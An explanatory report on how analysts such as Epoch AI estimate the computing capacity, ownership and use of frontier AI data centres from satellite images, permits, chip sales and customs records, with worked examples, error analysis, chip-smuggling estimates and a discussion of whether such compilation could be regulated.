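# Compiling public signals about frontier AI training runs: methods, risks and legal limits

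## What is being compiled, and what would it mean to regulate it?

Compiling public signals about frontier AI means gathering facts that anyone may lawfully see or buy, such as building permits, satellite images and chip sales, and combining them into an estimate that could not be made from any one of them alone. The estimate is usually of computing capacity, including how much a company has, where it is and when more will come into service. Capacity limits how large a model a company can train, but the companies that train the largest models rarely publish full figures, so researchers, investors, journalists and governments estimate them from outside.

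Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, is a simple example. Analysts at Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, had an overhead photograph of one building and a draft air permit with details of the site's cooling towers. They counted seven towers in the photograph, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that a formula for converting fan size into cooling capacity gave almost the same result as the water flow stated in a permit document. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimated the site's computing capacity at about 199,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit of computing capacity. It listed Google as the owner of the chips and "Google DeepMind (speculative)" as their user. Anyone could have read the permit or bought the photograph, but the capacity estimate and the guess about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were new.

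QTS, a company that builds data centres and leases them to others, is putting up seven buildings in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. In July 2025 it declined to tell reporters who would use them, according to The Gazette's *Fast start to Cedar Rapids data center projects* (2025). A year later, Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* (2026) still named no owner, though its estimate of the first phase's power matched a QTS shell company's request for 616 megawatts (MW) of electricity. On 30 October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) listed both the owner and the user of the chips as "Meta (speculative)". The satellite view in Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids*, with notes on an image taken a week before that update, lists "Meta" without marking it as speculative.

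### Runs, chips and megawatts

A training run is the continuous computation that fits a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to data. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham separates pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens (fragments of text), from the cheaper fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. Because people also use "training" more loosely, a report that a chip was used in "training" may concern only the cheaper stages.

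Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, uses the same chips and buildings as training. An outsider who sees cooling fans running at a data center may therefore be seeing signs of inference rather than training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 went to inference and the other half to research and training. It also estimates that most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs.

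Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the unit lawmakers use when they set size thresholds for AI models. Capacity is the number of operations that a set of chips can do each second. Analysts express it in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. Epoch adds up the chips' peak 8-bit operations per second and divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the figure for one H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit and warns that it leaves out memory and software, which also affect a chip's usefulness.

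A site's computing capacity is a poor measure of how much computation a training run used. A site of 100,000 H100e running at its theoretical peak for 90 days would do about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Real runs stay well below the peak, and a count of cooling fans does not show how long a run lasted or whether it used the whole site.

IT power is the electricity capacity for the computing equipment alone. Facility power is the capacity for the whole site, including cooling, and Epoch AI estimates that it is 20 to 50% higher. Comparing sources requires knowing which measure each one uses. For the first phase at Cedar Rapids, Epoch estimates 448 MW of IT power, while the shell company requested 616 MW. The figures are consistent because the ratio between them, about 1.4, is within Epoch's range. Both measure capacity, and actual consumption averages 60 to 80% of that.

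### Why a large run is hard to hide

Chips turn the electricity they draw into heat, which operators must remove from the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. A run of that size would need about 2.2 gigawatts of IT power at the ratio that Epoch AI's *QTS Eagle Mountain* (2026) projects for a new site in Utah (347,000 H100e on 304 MW). Epoch equates one gigawatt with the demand of roughly a million American homes. A developer can spread the run over several smaller sites, but the total heat stays the same.

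Outside a modern AI data centre, chillers or cooling towers stand around the buildings or on the roofs, backup diesel generators line the walls, and a substation sits nearby. Together, these features let an analyst tell the site from a warehouse. Because the generators emit pollutants, an operator in the United States normally needs an air permit, and the application adds a written record to the visible evidence.

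Some data centres are harder to identify. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, and sites below 100 MW are easy to miss. Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, so even the best open compiler is unsure how much it has missed.

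Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for this purpose, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from a picture. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports their view and concedes that satellites cannot see chips inside a building, but defends imagery as a way to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. Heim and Pilz seem right about images used alone, which is why analysts combine them with other sources. Permits list the generators, images show whether the cooling has been installed, and sales data suggest which chips were on the market when the building opened.

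### The signals

Satellite imagery is cheap. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre for commercial images, and the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellite supplies coarser ones free. Analysts can learn a lot from them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), on Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, treats coloured smears on the cooling fans as a sign that the fans were moving and the building was in operation. It also draws on water vapour above the towers, cars parked in front and a local government notice about a completed building. The estimate for the site was 81,000 H100e in November 2026.

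Permits are the most informative documents. Virginia's environmental regulator keeps a public list, *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (Virginia DEQ, 2026), and takes requests for anything missing from it. The name on a permit often doesn't make clear who is behind the project. Virginia DEQ (2024) addressed one permit to Quality Investment Properties Richmond, LLC, in Sandston, and Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* mentions a Meta holding company called Wildcat LLC. Cleanview, which sells a database of energy projects, also found 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project in a Texas permit archive, under the name Longhorn Data Center.

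Utility filings, like the one at Cedar Rapids, show how much electricity someone has requested. Tax and bond documents can identify the companies involved more directly. The Texas Comptroller, the state's tax authority, lists the companies registered at each data centre in its tax programme, including the cloud company CoreWeave at a site called HELO1. In Georgia, a county development authority approved a $700 million investment by X Corp in AI training hardware, a figure Epoch AI (2026) took from the bond resolution's fact sheet.

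Chip sales offer another way to estimate computing capacity. Manufacturers often don't disclose exact numbers, so analysts estimate them from financial reports and industry estimates. Epoch AI did this for a database that put the world total above 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI also attributes 71% of computing capacity at the end of 2025 to five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), so a large unlabelled data centre in Iowa has a short list of plausible owners.

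Some countries release or sell customs records, which list each shipment's sender, receiver and contents, and may reveal servers bound for a country or a site. Company statements include investor presentations, quarterly filings and Elon Musk's posts about his own data centres. Hiring is a weaker signal, though an advertisement for data centre technicians in a small town indicates where a data centre will be and roughly when it will open.

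Compiled public signals may still not identify who owns the chips at a site. Epoch AI's *QTS Richmond 3* (2026) attributes 144 MW and 175,000 H100 equivalents to a working site in Sandston but lists the chip owner as unknown.

### The compilers

Epoch publishes its estimates and its method for anyone to use. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that Epoch does this because most people who argue about AI's future lack the proprietary data that insiders have.

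Other compilers do similar work for money. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells companies a model of the data centre industry that draws on satellite images. It also estimates chip output, and its *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Huawei's 2024 shipments of AI chips at 507,000. Cleanview starts every entry from a public document but reserves exact power figures for paying customers, as its page on *Data centers in Iowa* shows. Customers of these firms pay mostly for the labour of compiling. Three people at Cleanview spent most of a summer on the first version of its data centre list.

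Journalists also compile public signals. A dataset reprinted in *American data centers* includes a reporter's notes on a permit file labelled "Apple - Platypus Development LLC", which even list the horsepower of the emergency generators. Cleanview sometimes works like a newsroom. For the Goodnight campus in Texas, it obtained documents on a 933 MW gas plant, commissioned a satellite image to check that the two buildings the plant would power were under construction, and then asked Google, which confirmed that it was a partner in the project.

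Governments compile this information as well as issuing permits. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, maintains an atlas of data centres built from open sources. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, also a US government laboratory, mapped working, unfinished and proposed data centres, along with the transmission and fibre-optic lines that connect them. FlowingData's *Map of data center infrastructure* (2026) shared that map with a joke about keeping it for when people need to cut the right cords.

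### What a law could take hold of

The mosaic theory is the legal argument that harmless pieces of information can become sensitive when combined. Governments have used it in court mainly to justify withholding their own documents, which differs from forbidding outsiders to compile public ones.

"Compiling" is too broad a term for legal analysis because it covers four acts: obtaining a signal, combining signals, using the result, and publishing or sharing it.

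An analyst can obtain a signal by downloading a permit, buying an image, requesting a record or flying a drone. Epoch sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones, and a drone flight raises questions of aviation law and trespass that a download does not. Combining signals in a spreadsheet may leave no outward sign, and a ban on it would be hard to distinguish from a ban on ordinary calculation. People can use the result to plan a power line, trade shares, watch a competitor or choose a target for sabotage. They can also publish it for everyone or give it privately to a single recipient, such as a foreign intelligence service.

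Private contracts already treat these acts differently. Epoch licenses its site photographs from commercial suppliers such as Airbus. It may count the fans in them and publish the count under an open licence, but that licence does not cover the photographs. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of Epoch's data, therefore reproduces the measurements and takes its overhead views from free European imagery. GDELT Cloud's *AI data centers* service also delivers Epoch's registry to subscribers on certain paid plans, so a rule that bound only the original compiler would come too late for copies already distributed.

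Instead of regulating the compiler, a government can withhold the signal at its origin, for instance by blacking out generator counts in a permit before the permit goes online. This is called source control, and companies can also practise it without a legal rule. The Gazette reports that when Google was scouting its own site in Cedar Rapids, some of the first meetings took place in employees' homes so that nobody would recognise the site selectors.

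"Regulable" is also ambiguous, since people use it for three different claims: that existing law already applies to an act, that a new law against it would be valid, and that such a law would be justified. For example, a legislature might consider a bill that forbids anyone to publish a data centre's estimated power without the owner's consent. The first claim depends on whether a statute or contract already forbids Epoch to publish its figure for Omaha. The second depends on the legislature's powers and on the rights, especially free speech, that limit them. The third depends on the harm the bill would prevent and on what neighbours, grid planners and regulators would lose. A court's ruling on the bill would not settle whether it is a good idea, and the lack of a law today does not settle whether a new one would be valid or justified.

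The answers also vary by country. Most of the sites in Epoch's database are in the United States, where the First Amendment restricts laws against publication. A compiler in London who studies a site in Inner Mongolia with images from a European satellite company faces different rules at nearly every step.

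## How do analysts estimate the computing capacity of a site?

Epoch AI has published a full account of how to estimate the number of chips at a site from a photograph of its roof. Its analysts find a site, measure the cooling equipment, estimate electrical power from the cooling, and divide that power by what one chip needs. They check their estimates against permits and company statements, and sometimes use those instead of measuring. A second method starts from chip makers' sales and follows the chips towards their owners. The two methods depend on each other, because nobody can photograph the chips inside a building and Epoch has to infer their type from what the owner has probably bought.

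### Finding and reading a site

Epoch AI finds most sites by following leads from company announcements, the press, social media, other databases and its own older list of GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips). The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, was already on that list. In Mississippi, press reports placed new Amazon data centres in Madison County. Epoch's analysts searched images of the county until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings on it to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, they found one Amazon and one Microsoft data centre by chance.

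A job advertisement can also start a search. In 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek advertised for a senior data centre maintenance engineer in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Analysts took this as a hint of a new site, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). The advertisement did not give the site's size, which Bloomberg's unnamed sources put at one gigawatt.

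Epoch AI mostly limits its database to sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it adds a planned site only once construction has begun. It counts buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or an operator and stand within roughly 10 kilometres of each other, and any ranking of the "largest" data centres depends on this rule.

The cooling equipment, backup generators and substation that distinguish a data centre from a warehouse also give clues to its size. Backup generators look like a row of plain rectangles beside the building, without fans on top. An air permit lists their number and rating. Operators often install enough generators to cover the site's peak demand, so adding up the ratings gives a first estimate of power, but Epoch warns that the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup than their peak demand. Substations limit how much power the grid can deliver.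 In the United States they are open concrete slabs covered in metal boxes and cables, but in China they are often inside a rectangular building, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that they may also be indoors in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates.

Cooling equipment is the best guide to what a site can run today, since images show whether it is already in place. Permits are a better guide to future capacity. A permit file may include blueprints, an exact address and the number of buildings planned, but it may not be updated when plans change. Company statements vary the most in how much detail they give. Crusoe, which is developing the Abilene campus, gave both the power capacity and the number of chips there in its 2024 impact report, far more than most developers disclose.

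### From fans to chips

To turn a picture of cooling equipment into megawatts, Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The inputs are things an analyst can measure from above: the type of unit, the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Air-cooled chillers, which blow air over coils of refrigerant, have one model. Cooling towers, which get rid of heat by evaporating water, have another. The result is a cooling capacity for each unit, and the first formula converts it into power for the computers:

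IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is there because power supplies and lights also give off heat. A cooling plant has to remove that heat along with the computers' own, so its capacity is somewhat larger than the IT power. To get from IT power to the power of the whole site, Epoch multiplies:

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Engineers normally calculate power usage effectiveness (PUE) by dividing a site's total energy consumption over some period by the consumption of its computing equipment. Epoch uses a peak version, the site's total power capacity divided by that of its computing equipment, which should be a little higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Its default is 1.2 for hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Google's ordinary PUE averaged 1.09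 in 2025, so 1.2 leaves a fair margin for hot weather.

The next step goes from power to chips:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power consumption of one AI chip, which manufacturers publish. The server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking parts that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch calculates the server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other makers' servers, it uses 1.74 for the two overheads combined, a figure it derived from one of Nvidia's designs.

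Last comes the conversion into the common unit:

H100e = chip quantity × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Suppose a building has 100 MW of IT power and its chips draw 1,000 watts each. With the combined overhead of 1.74, each chip needs 1,740 watts, so the building holds about 57,500 chips. If each chip performs like two and a half H100s, the building has about 144,000 H100e. If the analyst has guessed the wrong chip and each one only matches a single H100, the true figure is about 57,500 H100e, though the building would look the same from above.

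The estimate therefore depends heavily on choosing the right chip, which Epoch does using ownership data. It assumes that chips go into service one quarter after they are sold. Epoch therefore assigns a mix of the two generations of Google's own chips then arriving to a Google building that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia's B200 to a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025. This method could be circular, because Epoch's figures for xAI's chips come from its analysis of xAI's data centres, but Epoch says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data for this step.

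Chip data sheets and names can also mislead analysts. Nvidia usually quotes speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the numbers. Those speeds are double the ones that apply to most work, so Epoch halves them. The name GB200 refers to a package of two B200 chips, but people in the industry often use it for a single one. Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* reports that Elon Musk said 110,000 GB200s were running at xAI's Colossus 2 site. Read strictly, that would be 220,000 chips, but Epoch has found that such statements usually refer to single chips, which would make the total 110,000.

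When a company discloses its chip count, Epoch reverses the calculation, multiplying the count by the server power per chip and by 1.14 to get the IT power. Epoch trusts this method more than the cooling model but can rarely use it.

### Omaha and Abilene

The Google building in Omaha with the seven cooling towers is an unusually clean test of the cooling model because anyone can convert the water flow in its permit into megawatts. Epoch AI used the model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW for each of the fourteen fans. The permit gives a nominal capacity of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 15,000 British thermal units of heat per hour, or 4,396 watts. The permitted flow is therefore equivalent to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

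That result is impressive, but it tests only the first step of the estimate. Both numbers describe how much heat the towers could remove, not how much the computers produce. The IT power must be lower than the cooling capacity, and with Google's peak PUE of 1.2 it should be at least about 175 MW. That leaves a range of 35 MW for one building, before adding any uncertainty about the chips.

At Abilene, a more typical case, several sources disagree. The images show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which Epoch recognised as air-cooled chillers. Epoch also had direct reports of power capacity and an estimate based on the number of chips. Estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

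The midpoint of the range is about 165 MW, but Epoch chose a figure near the bottom after judging which sources were most credible. An analyst who trusted the highest source instead would have estimated 29% more capacity for every building. Epoch's approach seems reasonable, and it links to its calculations so that others can challenge them, but the result is still an estimate rather than a measurement.

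### How accurate are the estimates?

Epoch's model relies on specifications, but a cooling unit's real capacity can be between half and twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure.

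Those numbers make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch found larger errors at first and then adjusted the model using the same reference data. Epoch gives a more useful figure in a footnote, where it says it expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is about 71 to 140 MW. Epoch covered 96 sites in late November 2026, so about 19 of them should fall outside their ranges, and nobody knows which ones. The factor applies only to power, so a wrong guess about the chips would add further error to an estimate of computing capacity.

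The worst published mistake came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and their model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They knew this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned what the units were. An error that inflated the estimate by only half would have been much harder to notice.

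Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard building design, which has no obvious fans. This gap is significant because Amazon owns the site that Epoch ranks as the largest in the world by IT power, New Carlisle in Indiana, at 1,037 MW. Where Amazon uses its standard design, analysts have to rely on permits, generators and whatever the company discloses. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips give off more heat in the same space.

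Forecasts are a harder test than estimates of the present. When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it expected five American sites to pass one gigawatt of facility power by July 2026. Its figures from late November 2026 imply that three have now done so. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene each have enough IT power to exceed a gigawatt if their facility power is 1.3 times their IT power, the average ratio in the database. Microsoft's site at Fayetteville, near Atlanta, which Epoch had called borderline, has only 636 MW of IT power. Meta's Prometheus isn't among the five largest sites, so it has at most 473 MW. Epoch had also projected 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2 in 2026 and now estimates 1.1 million. Construction schedules seem to have caused more of the error than the cooling calculations, though this compares Epoch's forecasts only with its own later estimates.

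Coverage has improved faster than accuracy. At launch, the database held 13 sites with about 2.5 million H100e, roughly 15% of what chip makers had delivered worldwide. (Jacobs mistakenly reported the 15% as the share that remained hidden.) By December 2026 the share had roughly tripled, to 46%, even though the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The interval around the 46% is so wide partly because Epoch also has to estimate the world total.

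### Following the chips

The world total comes from *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of estimated sales. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed more than any other chip maker about how many chips it sells. Counting chips isn't enough, because new ones are much faster than old ones. For example, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

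The sales database covers Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, but leaves out most of China's smaller chip makers. ChinaTalk counted these makers one by one and found that companies such as Alibaba's chip arm T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin accounted for about 160,000 of the roughly 904,000 H100e from all Chinese makers. Leaving them out hardly affects a world total, but it lowers an estimate of China's own production by more than a sixth.

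The next database, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), assigns the chips to owners. It covers the largest American cloud companies, xAI, and Chinese customers as a group. Epoch consults it when it has to guess what is inside a Microsoft building. But the database tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and Epoch points out that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on. OpenAI, for example, rents the chips at Abilene from Oracle. The database therefore doesn't show which company trained a model, or where.

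Customs records show which countries chips end up in. Epoch AI used them to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself (*Geopolitics of AI*). However, customs codes cover much more than AI chips. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the code for processors and controllers as a stand-in for AI accelerators. World imports under that code came to $304 billion in 2023, but many of those chips went into ordinary electronics.

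Customs records become more revealing when two countries report the same trade differently. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. The gap alone doesn't prove smuggling, because it doesn't show what was shipped, and countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

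### Chips that nobody declares

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and sellers' accounts don't record smuggled chips as sales to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips by two methods and combines the results.

The first method counts chips as they leave legitimate trade. Epoch compiled cases from indictments and investigative reporting and estimated that chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s had allegedly been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia located about 86,000.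 The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or somewhere else, and Epoch's simulation allows for the possibility that none went to China. The simulation also discounts every case for the chance that the allegations are false or exaggerated, since most have not yet been tested in court.

Epoch then has to allow for smuggling that nobody caught. It assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. It bases this estimate partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). The detection rate is the least certain number in the calculation and the one that affects the total most. Lowering it from 80% to 10% multiplies the total by eight.

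The second method estimates sales of banned chips inside China. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch multiplies a range for the number of sellers by a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips sold per seller each year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling instead of using a reseller.

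| Estimate of computing capacity smuggled to China | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips leaving legitimate trade | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The combined interval is narrower than either of the original two, partly because of the averaging, as Epoch acknowledges. Averaging makes sense if the errors are independent, but both sets of evidence probably include some of the same chips. The agreement with ChinaTalk is also weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk and Epoch's second method both drew on an earlier estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.

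These figures are fragile. News of a single indictment involving Supermicro raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. If the figure of 660,000 is right, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing capacity. At the top of Epoch's range, they make up more than half.

### Horinger, where there are no permits to read

Analysts can use only part of the method when a site has few public records, as with Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. No public archive of air permits lists the campus's generators, so Epoch AI dated each building using seven high-resolution images, some official announcements and its own estimates of Huawei's chip sales.

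Land clearing began in October 2023. Epoch excludes one of the three zones because it never received the heavy cooling that AI work needs. By June 2025 the first building was running, with 42 MW of IT power. The evidence that it was running was coloured fringes on some of its fans in satellite images. Spinning blades can produce these fringes when a satellite's sensor records each colour at a slightly different moment. In March 2026 there was water vapour above that building but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it, so Epoch did not yet count Building 4. It added Building 4 in May and Building 5 in August, which brought the campus to 170 MW and 81,000 H100 equivalents.

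Epoch had to estimate when Building 2 would open. The local government announced that a "completion acceptance filing" had gone through around 23 September 2026. Epoch took this as the end of construction, allowed three months to install the servers, and estimated that the building would open on 22 December. The estimate is less precise than the exact date suggests, because it rests on an approximate filing date and an assumed installation time. For Building 6, which Epoch expects in February 2028, it averaged the time that earlier buildings took and the time that a similar one took at Huawei's campus in Wuhu.

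Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives more of Epoch's calculation. The four buildings with dense cooling, three of them already open, have a capacity of 286 MW. Epoch checked this against a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. The open buildings hold an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch also used the government announcement, and it scaled its estimates by a reported figure for how full the racks are in the whole Horinger development zone, about 76%. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei, il data center di Horinger visto dallo spazio* is therefore wrong to say that Epoch worked only from what is visible from above, and Xataka gives much the same mistaken impression.

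Multiplying 286 MW by that 76% gives 217 MW, almost exactly what Epoch projects for the four buildings once Building 2 opens. So 286 MW appears to be what the buildings could support with every rack full, and Epoch appears to have cut it by a quarter based on the average occupancy in a zone with dozens of other projects. If Huawei fills its racks more completely than its neighbours do, the campus is up to a third larger than the database shows.

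Official figures offer a rough check. The zone's authorities count 62 data centre projects at various stages and about 146,000 petaflops of AI computing, according to El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026). A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. Epoch's estimate for Huawei's campus alone is 160,000 petaflops, more than the official total for the entire zone. The number format probably explains the discrepancy. Epoch counts 8-bit operations, and AI chips typically do half as many operations per second at 16 bits. If the authorities count 16-bit operations, Huawei's campus accounts for about 80,000 of the 146,000 petaflops, which is plausible for China's leading chip maker. El Español doesn't give the format, so the comparison can't show whether Epoch's estimate is right.

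Epoch's comparison with the United States is more reliable. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and power explains only part of the difference. Colossus 2 gets roughly 1,175 H100 equivalents from each megawatt of IT power, compared with about 476 at Horinger. An error in the size of either building would not change these per-megawatt figures, provided that Epoch has identified the chips correctly.

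For China as a whole, the main risk is that analysts miss sites. When Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's data to compare countries, they described the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned capacity.

### Other ways to do it

The Federation of American Scientists used satellite images to check companies' claims. Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman in October 2024 and promised to have it running by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from 3 April showed that the builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna moved the date for the first phase to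 December 2026.

The same study looked at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where the local utility had published the capacity of two substations. A third substation was about as large as the one rated at 150 MW, so the study inferred a similar capacity, which an announcement by the utility confirmed. The site's cooling equipment, a mix of cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, gave a less precise estimate. Epoch's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW.

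Images can also show equipment that permits don't list. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

The study is more cautious than Epoch about what images can show. It describes them as poorly suited to finding sites from scratch or to following activity once a building is finished. The two disagree less than it seems about finding sites, since Epoch's search in Mississippi started from a newspaper report. But Epoch does use images to follow activity at finished buildings, looking for smeared fans and plumes of vapour. The study's author helped annotate images for Epoch's database, so the study is more useful as an explanation of the method than as a test of it.

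Companies buy SemiAnalysis's data centre model to forecast construction or energy use. It may well be better than Epoch's, but outsiders can't tell because they can't repeat the calculations or work out an error rate. Epoch's free estimates also draw on commercial ones. For example, one of the figures Epoch cited when choosing its default PUE for ordinary operators came from a public SemiAnalysis post.

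## How much do public signals reveal about a particular training run?

Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity would not show what the chips were doing. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX. SpaceX now owns xAI, the Anthropic rival that built the site. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the site has more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, and the extra capacity will serve Claude's paying subscribers, which means inference. The chips and cooling equipment stayed in place, so an analyst estimating capacity by counting fans would have reached the same figure before and after the deal, even though a different company was now using the site.

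Public signals can usually show whether a company had enough chips for a run of a given size, but they seldom show whether the run took place, how large it was or which model it produced.

### Who is using the chips?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, often on secret terms. Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or what share of it they use.

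A very large AI site is not necessarily used by one of the famous laboratories. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's laboratory and xAI together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Its median estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100e, when the world total was about 15 million. The very largest sites are probably more likely to be used by one of these laboratories, because few companies can afford to rent them.

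The figures for each laboratory are also uncertain. Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other AI products.

Colossus 2, xAI's newer site, is about as well documented as an AI data centre gets. In May 2026 SpaceX published a filing for its stock market listing. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes a passage in which the company said that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 and that Anthropic was renting capacity across Colossus 2 and the older site. Elon Musk had already written that training had moved to Colossus 2, and Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) reproduces his remark.

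Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so this is strong evidence of where xAI was training Grok 5. The filing doesn't show how much of the site the run used, and xAI was not the only company there. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did part of the training for its Composer model at Colossus 2. The start-up Reflection AI signed up for chips there in June.

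The price of a cloud contract gives a rough idea of how much computing capacity it covers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Epoch's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for an older Nvidia chip. At those prices, Anthropic's payment would cover between about 570,000 and 1.1 million such chips, far more than Colossus 1 holds. Anthropic therefore seems to have taken a large part of Colossus 2 as well, unless SpaceX is charging well above the usual rate. Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so even if it is correct to attribute this capacity to Anthropic now, that may be out of date a few months later.

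### From a site to a number of operations

An analyst who has settled on a user can estimate the size of a run by multiplying five quantities:

Training compute = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × share of the site used × time

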